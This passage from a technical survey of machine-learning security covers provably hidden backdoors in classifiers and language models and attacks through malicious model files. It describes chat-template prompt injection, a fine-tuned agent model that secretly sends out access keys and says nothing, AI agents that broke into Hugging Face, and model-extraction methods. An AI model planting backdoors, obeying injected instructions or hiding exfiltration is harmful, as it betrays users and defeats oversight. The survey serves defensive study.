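The provider picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s and draws the random table so that every row gives almost zero when applied to z. For example, the row (0.5, 1.2, 0.7) applied to z = (1, −1, 1) gives 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0. The inputs (4, 7, 2) and (5, 6, 3) differ by exactly z, and the row gives 11.8 for both. The later layers receive almost the same numbers for both inputs, so the network gives almost the same output.

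Here the provider can change every part of an input and still get nearly the same output. If lattice problems are hard, nobody else can find even one such pair of inputs. Unlike in the bank example, the provider cannot turn a rejection into an approval with a tiny change. This ability seems most useful against software that compares outputs, for instance to decide whether two pictures match. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated it on a small network with pictures of ankle boots.

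Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best possible test for the backdoor has an advantage of √(m/n). With n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100, the advantage is 0.1, so if tampering is as likely as not, an inspector would be right about 55% of the time. The inspector can come close to this limit by summing the squares of all the numbers in the table, because a tampered table tends to have a slightly smaller total. The result is weak evidence about one model, but a regulator who collected hundreds of models from the same provider could combine the results into stronger evidence.

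The same construction can be used honestly, to prove who trained a model. A trainer who has planted z can reveal it, and anyone can then check that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for a list of zeros. Nobody without z can produce a list that passes this check, even after studying all the weights. Because z is no longer secret once revealed, Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof for repeated use, which shows that the trainer knows z without disclosing it.

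The other two papers, both from May, deal with image classifiers used in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start from a finished model, such as a publisher might put on Hugging Face. They add a faint pattern to a few columns of weights in its final layers and hide it with random noise. The model then assigns pictures with a slight overlay to a class the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10, this worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model's design. Three scanners did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

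They prove that finding the pattern is at least as hard as sparse PCA, but the proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, not with the original. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that normal training no longer produces such a noisy model. A customer who asks why the weights are noisy might therefore find grounds for suspicion. Accuracy is a second weak point. The noisy copy should give the same answers as the original, so a backdoored model indistinguishable from the copy should be about as accurate. The backdoored models lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. This loss doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns very large models, but a customer who also had the original could see the difference.

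Eggen and colleagues make a weaker claim for their own method, conjecturing but not proving that nobody can detect it in practice. A network that has learned to separate two classes must contain an internal direction from one to the other. They find this direction with a few sample pictures, strengthen it in the weights just before the output, and calculate a change to the input that pushes a picture along it. The attack succeeded consistently on two common designs, ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer, with almost no loss of accuracy.

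| Backdoor | Models covered | What the inspector may see | Why detection should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Any classifier | Decisions only | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features (2022) | One hidden layer of random cosine features | All weights | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU units (2022) | One hidden layer of random units | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
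| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | All weights | Proved without limiting the inspector's computing power |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Existing image classifiers | All weights, but not the original model | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer | All weights, but no clean model | Conjecture |

White-box undetectability results now cover models closer to those a bank might buy. For ordinary deep networks, however, the claim that a backdoor is provably impossible to find, and not just hard to find with today's scanners, still depends on a debatable comparison or a conjecture.

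### Poisoned data and language models

Most experimental backdoors, including those in *BadNets*, enter the model through poisoned training data. Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) argues that such backdoors cannot have the asymmetric security of a digital signature, where one party can produce valid examples and nobody else can work out the rule.

Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs trigger the backdoor, and the rule enters training only through the labels on the poisoned examples. The backdoor works only if the attacker's model can learn the rule from those examples, and in that case a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. Making the rule too hard to learn from examples would also stop the backdoor from working.

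Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule asked whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. The other rule used a weighted sum with 16 secret weights, a problem that cryptographers consider hard at larger sizes. Attackers and defenders both scored about 50%, which is chance.

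This result limits the argument about the bank but does not refute it. The constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues put the secret into the weights or the random numbers, and Kaneko explicitly excludes both routes. A company that runs the whole training can use them, unlike one that only supplies training data. The defender in the proof also needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which a bank that suspects nothing does not have.

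A defender can try to obtain such examples by scanning the model itself. Kaneko ran Piccolo, a 2022 tool that searches for words that trigger a backdoor, on language models that misbehaved only when an input contained every string in a secret set. With one or two strings, the defender reconstructed the rule as easily as if the attacker had disclosed the labels. With three to eight, it generally took about three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. A bank's task would be harder, because the scanner was given the sentence the backdoored model would produce, while a bank would not know what misbehaviour to look for.

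Scanners that read weights can also do well against backdoors learned from data. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for example, achieved a perfect score on LoRA files. Cryptographic backdoors in language models are harder to detect. According to Eggen and colleagues, a 2024 construction by Draguns and others builds cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights, so that no efficient search can find an input that activates the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. A tool like Piccolo, which works by finding the trigger, would therefore fail, though an inspector might still notice that the weights look unusual.

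### Remedies that do not need detection

A bank that cannot detect a backdoor can still try to disrupt it, for instance by training the classifier a little further on its own data. This does not remove the signature backdoor. The part of the network that checks signatures outputs a constant zero on ordinary applications, so training does not change it, just as it did not change the closed traps of Feng and Tramèr. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a provider can make any network immune to further training by combining three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects only one copy and leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero and training changes nothing. A bank would surely notice that its extra training had no effect, which makes this trick less alarming than it sounds.

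Nobody has proved that the random Fourier features backdoor survives further training. In experiments on image classifiers, Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in some settings but not others. Eggen and colleagues tried removing inactive weights and then fine-tuning, as well as clipping the weights and adding noise to them, but none of these methods removed their backdoor without ruining the model.

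Another remedy changes how the bank uses the classifier. The bank adds random noise to each application many times, scores all the noisy versions and takes the average. If scores run from −1 to 1 and σ is the size of the noise, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the averaged score s̄ satisfies

$$|\bar s(x)-\bar s(x')| \;\le\; \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

With σ = 10 and an alteration of length 1, the score can move by at most 0.38, so an application that scored −0.5 stays rejected. This limit holds however the provider trained the model. But if the provider's alterations have length 10, the limit is 3.8, which is more than the whole scale, so it gives no protection. More noise would lower the limit but make the classifier less accurate. A provider who knows how much noise the bank adds can design the backdoor to use alterations too large for that noise to protect against.

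*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness of averaging. It ensures that similar applications get similar scores, but not that the scores are right. A provider who wants a friend to get a loan can make the classifier approve every application that resembles the friend's. The average is then wrong too, and overall accuracy hardly changes because so few real applicants resemble the friend.

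Their own remedy removes backdoors without looking for them, which they compare to washing hands whether or not germs are present. The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo 100 is wrong for 15% of inputs, and the user needs 37 + 45. The user picks a random number, say 62, and asks the program for 37 + 62, which is 99, and for 45 − 62, which is 83 modulo 100. The user then asks for 99 + 83 and gets the correct answer, 82. Each question on its own looks random, so whoever planted the errors could not aim them at 37 + 45. At most 45% of such rounds go wrong, so the majority answer over many rounds is almost certainly right.

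For a loan classifier, the bank would run the model on random applications that are mathematically related to the real one, then combine the answers. This works only if the bank knows how the correct answers to those applications are related. Goldwasser and colleagues give methods for cases where the true labels are close to a weighted sum of the inputs, a polynomial, or certain simple logical rules such as a shallow decision tree. They assume nothing about the model, which its maker may have tampered with in any way. They also show that no method can work without some assumption about the real data.

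The result therefore helps most with simple relationships, for which the bank has the least need of an outside expert. If creditworthiness were close to a weighted sum of the fields on the loan application, the bank could estimate the weights itself. The method could still save the bank some data and computing, but nobody has extended it to the complicated relationships that people buy deep networks to model.

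### Buying computing power and buying expertise

The remaining remedy is to check the training itself by requiring the provider to prove mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. In the random Fourier features backdoor, however, the provider does both and tampers only with the random numbers, so the proof must cover those too. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this. The bank can supply the random numbers, the provider can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

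With trusted random numbers, a proof of this kind would stop every backdoor in the table, because the agreed algorithm includes neither the signature check nor the changes that Choudhary and Eggen and their colleagues make to the weights. The main drawback is that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training.

All this assumes that the bank can specify the agreed algorithm. A bank that has its own specialists and lacks only processors can do that. It writes down the model design, the data, the training steps and the source of the random numbers. The provider then has nothing to decide and supplies only computation, which the bank can check.

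Many banks go to a provider because they don't know how to train a model. The provider then chooses the design, cleans the data, perhaps adds its own, and writes the training code. A proof that the provider followed its training plan would not expose a malicious plan, just as a faithful replay would not expose GradLock. The plan could include poisoned examples or starting weights that already contain a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call this situation considerably harder and leave it for future work.

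A bank in this position can still insist on supplying the random numbers used in training, which takes little effort and removes one way for the trainer to cheat. It can also pay an independent expert to specify the training and a different company to carry it out and prove that it followed the specification. That company then has little opportunity to cheat, but the bank has to trust the expert.

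## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

A model publisher can attack the computer that runs the model. Some model files contain programs, and some models load only if the user agrees to run the publisher's code. These attacks take much less skill than the one in the bank's case, where the training company needed advanced cryptography to hide its backdoor and gained control only over loan decisions.

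Suppose the clinic wants an assistant that drafts letters to patients, so it downloads a language model from Hugging Face and runs it on its own computers. The adversary is whoever uploaded the files, perhaps under a name that resembles a well-known company's or through a stolen account. They control every file in the *repository*, the folder that holds the model on the hub, and can change the files later. They usually want passwords, free computing power or remote control of the machine. An intruder broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although threat models of this kind usually assume that the hub is honest and secure.

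### How a model can run code

Many older models come as *pickle* files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding them. Those instructions can call other functions on the computer, so just loading the file can start a program its author chose. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources. ReversingLabs, a security company, found malicious pickle models on Hugging Face in 2025. Since version 2.6, the widely used machine learning library PyTorch has loaded only a model's weights by default, which blocks such programs.

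Custom code, which some publishers ship as Python files beside the weights, is a more open route for an attack. Li and colleagues used it to steal fine-tuning data, but it can also install malware before any weights load. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, is meant to run these files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The code then runs with the user's permissions.

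The *chat template* is a less obvious program, a short script that turns a conversation into the single text that a language model reads. An ordinary template marks where each speaker's turn begins and may add a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant". Most loading software runs templates in a restricted environment where they cannot access the rest of the computer, but a malicious template can still add instructions to the conversation without the user seeing them.

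Pillar Security demonstrated a chat template backdoor in July 2025. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel et al., 2026) then tested the attack on 18 models and four programs for running them. The malicious templates added the attacker's instructions only when a chosen phrase appeared in the conversation, and otherwise behaved exactly like the originals. The attack worked reliably, and it also worked on *agents*, language models that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. In two existing agent programs, it led to credential theft and code tampering.

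Fogel and colleagues attribute their results to the models' skill at following instructions, not to a fault in the models. If that is right, better models won't solve the problem. The attack also takes far fewer resources than the backdoors that outsiders plant during training. In *BadTemplate* (2026), another study of the same weakness, the attacker only had to edit the template, without training anything.

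### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face's *safetensors* format stores weights as plain numbers, with no instructions for rebuilding objects, so loading a safetensors file can't start a program the way loading a pickle file can. The format also leaves no room for extra data, which matters because of a weakness in its main alternative for home and office computers.

That alternative is GGUF, which packs the weights and the chat template into one file. A list near the start of the file gives the position of each *tensor*, or table of weights. If the weights start at byte 1,000 and the last tensor ends 9,000 bytes later, the loading software stops reading at byte 10,000, even if the file continues. An attacker can attach a whole program after that point without changing how the model behaves. The safetensors loader rejects any file whose listed tensors do not fill it exactly.

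Safetensors does not make the rest of the repository safe, because the repository can still include Python files and a chat template, which safetensors models keep in a separate file. An attacker can also hide a program in the low-order bits of the weights, as the EvilModel project showed in 2021, though something else would have to extract and start it.

The loading software can have faults too. Keras, another machine learning library, has a file format meant to be safe. In early 2025 researchers disclosed a way to run code through the steps Keras uses to rebuild a model, even in its safe mode. Digregorio and colleagues report that Hugging Face added a detection rule from one scanner company, but that other scanners on the hub still missed the attack weeks later.

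### Five models in November 2026

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher who writes as Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports 2,428 total downloads of the five models by the following day.

An account called Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026). Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected companies to release soon. The other two held malicious files of "uncensored" models, which answer requests that the original versions refuse. After the last table of weights, each file carried an 11.47 MB Windows program, too small to stand out in a file of several gigabytes. The program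 could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

At first the chat templates were clean, so nothing started the program hidden in the model file. On 26 November Mir2k replaced them with templates containing an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to paste into the Windows command line. Anyone who pasted it would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. Mir2k replaced the templates again that day because the first replacement searched only one folder for the model file.

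The other three models came from an account called timdedid and were identical copies of one file that targeted coding agents. When a common phrase appeared in the user's message, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it secretly. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown.

Loading any of the five models did no harm on its own. Mir2k's attack needed a person to paste the line, and timdedid's needed an agent with permission to run commands. Many people would paste the line or grant that permission without much thought, since they use these models to get commands and code.

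Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a copy of the timdedid model was still available that day on Ollama, another site for downloading models. The German site confirmed the match by comparing checksums, without downloading the model. The Ollama copy had been downloaded 173 times. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove files that people have already saved.

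### What the scan could and could not find

Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün explains in the report that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person can download a model several times, and automated systems download models too. The two Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the downloads. Düzgün took the count only a day after Mir2k added the instruction that starts the malware to the templates, so many of those copies probably contained the program without that instruction. The number of people who ran the malware is unknown.

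*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports a scan of 226,310 GGUF repositories. The scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them and looked for data hidden in GGUF files. Five malicious repositories would be about one in 45,000, but that figure doesn't measure how common malicious models are, because the scan covered a single day, did not look for harmful behaviour in the weights, and could not include repositories that Hugging Face had already removed.

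A scan's results depend on which parts of a file it checks. In an earlier scan, James Hodgkinson of the software company Splunk examined the templates of about 157,000 GGUF models that were on the hub in January 2026. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* reports that he found nothing malicious and calls template poisoning a "plausible but currently unexploited risk". To save time, his scanner fetched only about the first 20 MB of each file, which was enough to read the templates but would have missed a program attached at the end. A scan of templates alone would also have cleared both Mir2k models on 25 November, one day before they became dangerous.

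### Fake models that were only malware

In October, the security company Pluto Security reported that seven accounts had published 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Qwen2, an Alibaba language model. Unlike the November files, which held working models, the most popular repository contained no model. It had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads, according to Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*.

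The attacker wanted servers with powerful processors. If the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the publisher's Python script installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the script because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and this was ordinary Python code that did something harmful. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, another 19 repositories appeared within days.

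Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. So this campaign had real victims, though probably far fewer than 32,000.

On 24 November JFrog, another security company, found a fake Llama model whose files stole credentials from the servers that loaded them. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent built for hacking had made and uploaded it. When the agent tested the model on its own machine, the malware published the agent's access key and database password. The model combined all the routes described above: custom code, two pickle files and a template that tried to break out of its restricted environment. Up-to-date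 software would have stopped the pickle files and the template, but not the custom code once a user had allowed it.

Five hours later, the same account published another fake model, with custom code and no weights. Hugging Face gave no warning about it but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog knew of no victim other than the agent.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found around 45,000 repositories whose models need custom code on five platforms: Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. Hugging Face alone had about 2.1 million models at the time, so no more than about 2% of its models can be among them. A clinic that refused all custom code would lose access to few models, although these include some famous ones, such as DeepSeek-R1, which Siddiq and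 colleagues use as their example.

Siddiq and colleagues identified the files that run when a user loads a model, then checked them with three tools that look for programming weaknesses and a fourth that looks for known malware. A weakness such as an outdated encryption method is not evidence of an attack, so the figure of 45,000 repositories measures exposure rather than malice. The platforms protect users with warnings, scans and settings like `trust_remote_code`, but the researchers found that enforcement varied between platforms and that unsafe defaults were widespread. They also read more than 600 developer discussions and found continuing confusion about what running a publisher's code involves.

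### A safe file is not a safe model

The clinic could refuse custom code, read the template and accept only safetensors files, but these precautions are not enough if the model works as an agent. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (October 2026), JFrog researchers Haryati and Zychlinski fine-tuned an open Qwen model with eight billion weights to steal secrets. When the model can run commands, it begins the conversation by reading a secret, such as an access key, from the computer it is working on and sending it out. It then answers the user normally and doesn't mention what it did.

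This attack puts the behaviour in the model's weights, like the backdoors in the bank's classifier. Unlike the other attacks, it puts no malicious code in any file, so a file scanner won't detect it. The model also behaves normally in a plain chat window, where a cautious clinic would probably try it. Explicit instructions against the behaviour failed to prevent it in all 20 trials. The training took about three hours on one Apple computer.

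The attack works only if the agent software runs the model's first command without asking anyone, a secret is within reach, and there is a way to send it out. Haryati and Zychlinski sent it through the lookup service that translates website names into numerical addresses, which many otherwise closed systems leave open. They could stop the leak by letting the model look up only approved names, and the refused lookups then served as an alarm. Planting a fake secret and watching for it in the lookup records also exposed the theft.

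### What a downloader trusts

The clinic first has to trust that the publisher is who the name suggests. In May 2026 a repository that imitated an OpenAI release reached Hugging Face's list of trending models with more than 200,000 downloads. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reported that the repository had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. In an earlier version of the report, HiddenLayer called the download count "likely artificially inflated". Pillar Security says users of GGUF files assume that a model with thousands of downloads is safe, so inflating the count is an effective way to deceive them.

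Uncensored models also make good bait because users can't check them against an official version, which the original developer usually doesn't publish. Demand for them is large. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels like "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

The clinic also trusts the hub to deliver the files that the publisher uploaded. An intruder was inside part of Hugging Face's systems from 9 to 13 July 2026 (dates from Fortune, 2026). The intruder got in through a malicious dataset, which used custom loading code and a template in a configuration file to run commands on one of the computers that process uploads. The same two kinds of hidden program also endanger the hub's users. The intruder then collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal systems.

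The intruder was a group of AI agents. OpenAI later said that its own models had caused the break-in during an evaluation with deliberately reduced safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions, most of which achieved nothing.

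In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face acknowledged unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, and it verified that its own software packages were clean. It closed the two routes that the dataset had used, replaced the stolen credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens. As far as anyone knows, downloaders were unharmed, but they have only Hugging Face's own investigation to rely on. An intruder who could write to public repositories could have altered thousands of trusted models at once.

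Users must also trust the software that loads a model. In June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a model's configuration file run code even with `trust_remote_code` off. Organisations that had followed Hugging Face's security advice were still exposed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model load* (2026). The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, according to Tarre's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026).

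Anyone who downloads a model again, or whose software automatically fetches the newest version, trusts the publisher's future changes. Mir2k's templates were harmless for up to four days before they changed.

### Which precautions help

| Precaution | Impostor publisher | Compromised hub | Flawed loading software | Malicious update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Finds known kinds of malware | Helps if the clinic runs its own scanner | Helps once the flaw is known | Helps if the clinic scans every version |
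| Signature | Works if the clinic has the real publisher's key | Works if the publisher keeps the key off the hub | No help | No help if the publisher is malicious |
| Checksum | Works if the real publisher supplies it elsewhere | Works if it comes from outside the hub | No help | Shows that the file has changed |
| Pinned version | No help | Helps only with a saved copy | No help | Works |
| Isolation | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

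Scanning is the most widely used defense so far, but it also has the most recorded failures. Hugging Face runs general antivirus tools and scanners made for models, yet they missed the most popular fake Qwen2 model, JFrog's model with no weights, and the Mir2k files. Most of these scanners compare files with known patterns, so they miss a new trick until someone adds a rule for it. Düzgün has released a free tool that checks GGUF files for suspicious templates and hidden data, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. *BadTemplate* suggests asking a language model to judge whether a template is malicious.

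Digregorio and colleagues instead monitor what a model does to the computer. A model rarely needs to open network connections or start other programs while loading or answering, so their system flags anything outside a short list of expected actions. It caught every attack in their tests and raised no false alarms on 77,974 real models from Hugging Face. This is strong evidence that the system works against malware that attacks the computer directly. It would probably have missed Mir2k's attack, in which the model only wrote text and the user acted on it, and would probably also miss attacks through an agent whose commands run in a separate program.

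A clinic could use a digital signature to detect whether an intruder at the hub had altered the file, and to detect an impostor if it knew the real publisher's key. But Mir2k could have put valid signatures on both of its models. Pillar Security also pointed out that GGUF models, unlike ordinary software, have no established signing system, so a clinic will currently rarely find a signature to check.

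Checksums are easier to get but prove less. A checksum from the same page as the file gives no protection if an intruder controls the page. Checksums are more useful for recognising a file already known to be malicious, which is how KIberblick identified the copy on Ollama.

*Pinning* means telling the software to load one particular version of a repository and ignore later ones. A clinic that had pinned a Mir2k model on 24 November would still have had the malware on its disk, but not the template that got people to start it. Keeping a saved copy is safer, since the clinic doesn't depend on the hub to deliver the same version again. The loading software, however, needs to be updated, because a clinic that had pinned an affected version of Transformers would have kept the June flaw.

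Isolation means running the model on a physical or virtual machine with nothing valuable on it and little or no network access. It is the only one of these precautions that doesn't depend on recognising or trusting the publisher, but it is easy to get wrong. One of the later fake Qwen2 models could break out of a container and take over the server. Blocking all traffic except to Hugging Face still lets data out, because the credential stealer JFrog reported sent what it stole to a repository on the hub. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) had described the same method in April, in malware unrelated to models. The clinic should therefore allow downloads from the hub but block uploads.

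Isolation works best when the model can't access anything worth stealing. A clinic that uses a model to draft letters can withhold passwords and command-line access, because the model needs neither. The model does need patients' details, so the clinic has reason to block all network access, including DNS lookups. An agent that has to install software or consult websites needs a network connection, so the clinic still has to trust the model's publisher.

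## Copying a model through its paid interface

Suppose the clinic's own classifier works well, and the clinic starts charging other hospitals a small fee per scan to use it. The adversary is a paying customer with black-box access who wants to copy the model for less than it cost to build. Researchers call this *model extraction*. The provider is honest here, unlike the providers in a later case who cheat their customers.

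A customer may copy a model to stop paying for each answer. A fraudster may copy a bank's fraud detector to find out in private which transactions get past it. Someone who wants the training data can attack a copy for as long as they like, without the owner seeing the queries.

### Solving for the weights

The simplest models give themselves away through ordinary algebra, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed on commercial services. Take *logistic regression*, a common choice for yes-or-no decisions such as loans. It multiplies each of the applicant's details by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p. With only two details, income x₁ and existing debt x₂, the probability of approval is

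$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b.$$

The right-hand version is a linear equation in the unknowns w₁, w₂ and b. The customer knows x₁ and x₂, having chosen them, and the service returns p as a confidence score. Three unknowns need three queries:

| Income x₁ | Debt x₂ | Score returned | ln(p/(1−p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | b = −0.5 |
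| 1 | 0 | 0.8176 | 1.5 | w₁ + b = 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ + b = −1.5 |

The weights are therefore 2 for income and −1 for debt, and the customer can work out any applicant's score without the bank. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to recover it, provided that each query adds new information. For example, asking about incomes of 0, 1 and 2 with no debt would reveal nothing about the weight on debt.

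The number of queries needed to copy a model doesn't depend on how much data it was trained on. A bank could spend years collecting loan records, and a customer could copy the resulting model with three queries. On the two-class datasets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, copying took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per thousand queries, even 113 queries cost less than 10 cents.

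### Which services and models they copied

Tramèr and colleagues attacked Amazon's service and BigML, a company that let customers charge others to use their models. They trained the target models in their own accounts on public data, so no real business lost anything. Each copy in the table agreed with its original on every input they tested.

| Service | Model | Data | Queries | Time (seconds) |
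|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records, to predict income | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German loan applicants | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on how people like their steak | 4,013 | 2,088 |

The digit model has 64 features and ten classes, and each class has its own 65 unknowns, for a total of 650. The census model took more queries because Amazon sorted numbers such as age into bands before using them, and the attackers first had to find the edges of the bands by gradually changing an input and watching for a jump in the score. The two Amazon attacks cost 7 and 15 cents.

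A decision tree scores applicants through a series of tests, such as whether income is above 40, so an attacker has no equation to solve. Every applicant who reaches the same end point gets the same score, which the attacker can use as a label for that end point. If changing one detail changes the score, the attacker has found a test in the tree and can narrow down its threshold by repeated halving. BigML also answered queries with missing details, which showed where the tree had stopped and reduced the number of queries needed to copy it. For a tree trained on US tax data, the number fell from 101,057 to 29,609.

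Copying a model can also help an attacker steal data. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face recognition model, using about 20,600 queries per face. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy on their own computer to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people it could recognise. The earlier method would have taken around 800,000 queries.

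### When the service returns only labels

If the service returns only "approve" or "reject" instead of a score, an attacker can still find the boundary between the two decisions. The attacker takes one approved and one rejected application and repeatedly halves the distance between them, keeping one on each side of the boundary. When they nearly meet, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is almost zero, which gives the attacker an equation for the weights and the constant. Enough such points determine the boundary but not the scores, because doubling every weight and the constant would leave each decision the same.

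This method needed about 2,050 queries on average for two-class models, 50 times as many as with scores. Another method needed fewer queries. It trained a copy on the labels, asked the service about the inputs on which the copy was least certain, and trained the copy again. It reached more than 99% agreement after 827 queries on average. Logistic regressions with several classes took about 26,000 queries, and small neural networks took 108,200 to reach 99.2% agreement. Tramèr and colleagues were unsure whether a greater effort to copy neural networks would cost less than paying for the answers honestly.

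Withholding scores makes copying more expensive, by a factor of 50 to 100 for the simple models. Whether that deters someone depends on what the copy is worth to them. It would stop a customer who wants to save a few dollars, but not a fraudster who hopes to get past a bank's detector.

### Recovering one layer of a language model

Nobody can copy a large language model by solving for its billions of weights in this way. But in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one complete layer from models OpenAI was selling.

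A language model reads a text and gives every *token* in its vocabulary, meaning a word or piece of a word, a score for how well it would fit next. These scores are *logits*. In its last step the model has a list g of h internal numbers and multiplies it by a table of weights W, which has a row for each token:

$$z = W g$$

The model's width, h, is far smaller than its vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of Meta's first Llama models ranged from 4,096 to 8,192. Each long list of scores therefore depends on a much shorter list of numbers, which leaves a pattern in the scores.

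In a toy model with four tokens and a width of 2, three prompts might produce the scores (3, 1, 4, 5), (1, 2, 3, 0) and (2, −1, 1, 5). The third list is the first minus the second. Any other prompt will also produce a combination of the first two lists, because the model computes each list from two internal numbers. The attacker can therefore find the width by counting the independent lists.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of others. The attacker instead makes the lists the columns of a table Q and computes its *singular values*, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. These values fall sharply after the last direction that reflects the model rather than rounding error. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The result for GPT-2 Small, 757 instead of 768, seemed to be an error until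 Carlini and colleagues found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same calculation yields the layer itself. It splits Q into three factors, and the first two multiplied together equal the layer up to an unknown square table G:

$$Q = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad U\Sigma = W G$$

In the toy example, the first two lists define the same plane as the two columns of W, but they don't show which two directions in that plane the model uses. No customer could find this out from the answers, because a model with WG as its last layer and a compensating change just before it would give the same answers.

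OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a *logit bias*, a bonus or penalty on the score of any token they chose. An attacker could use this bias to recover the other tokens' scores. Suppose the attacker adds 20 to the score of an unlikely token, which lifts it into the top five, and the service returns −0.1 for that token and −5.1 for the token that is normally most likely. The unlikely token is ahead by 5 with the bonus, so it is 15 behind without it. Each query gives four tokens' scores relative to a fifth, and the attacker repeats the process until it covers the whole vocabulary.

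Extracting the whole layer cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage, and revealed widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had never published. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Carlini and colleagues spent $200 and $800 to find only the width. They estimated that extracting the layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. OpenAI had given permission for the experiments, confirmed the widths, and asked the researchers not to publish those for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

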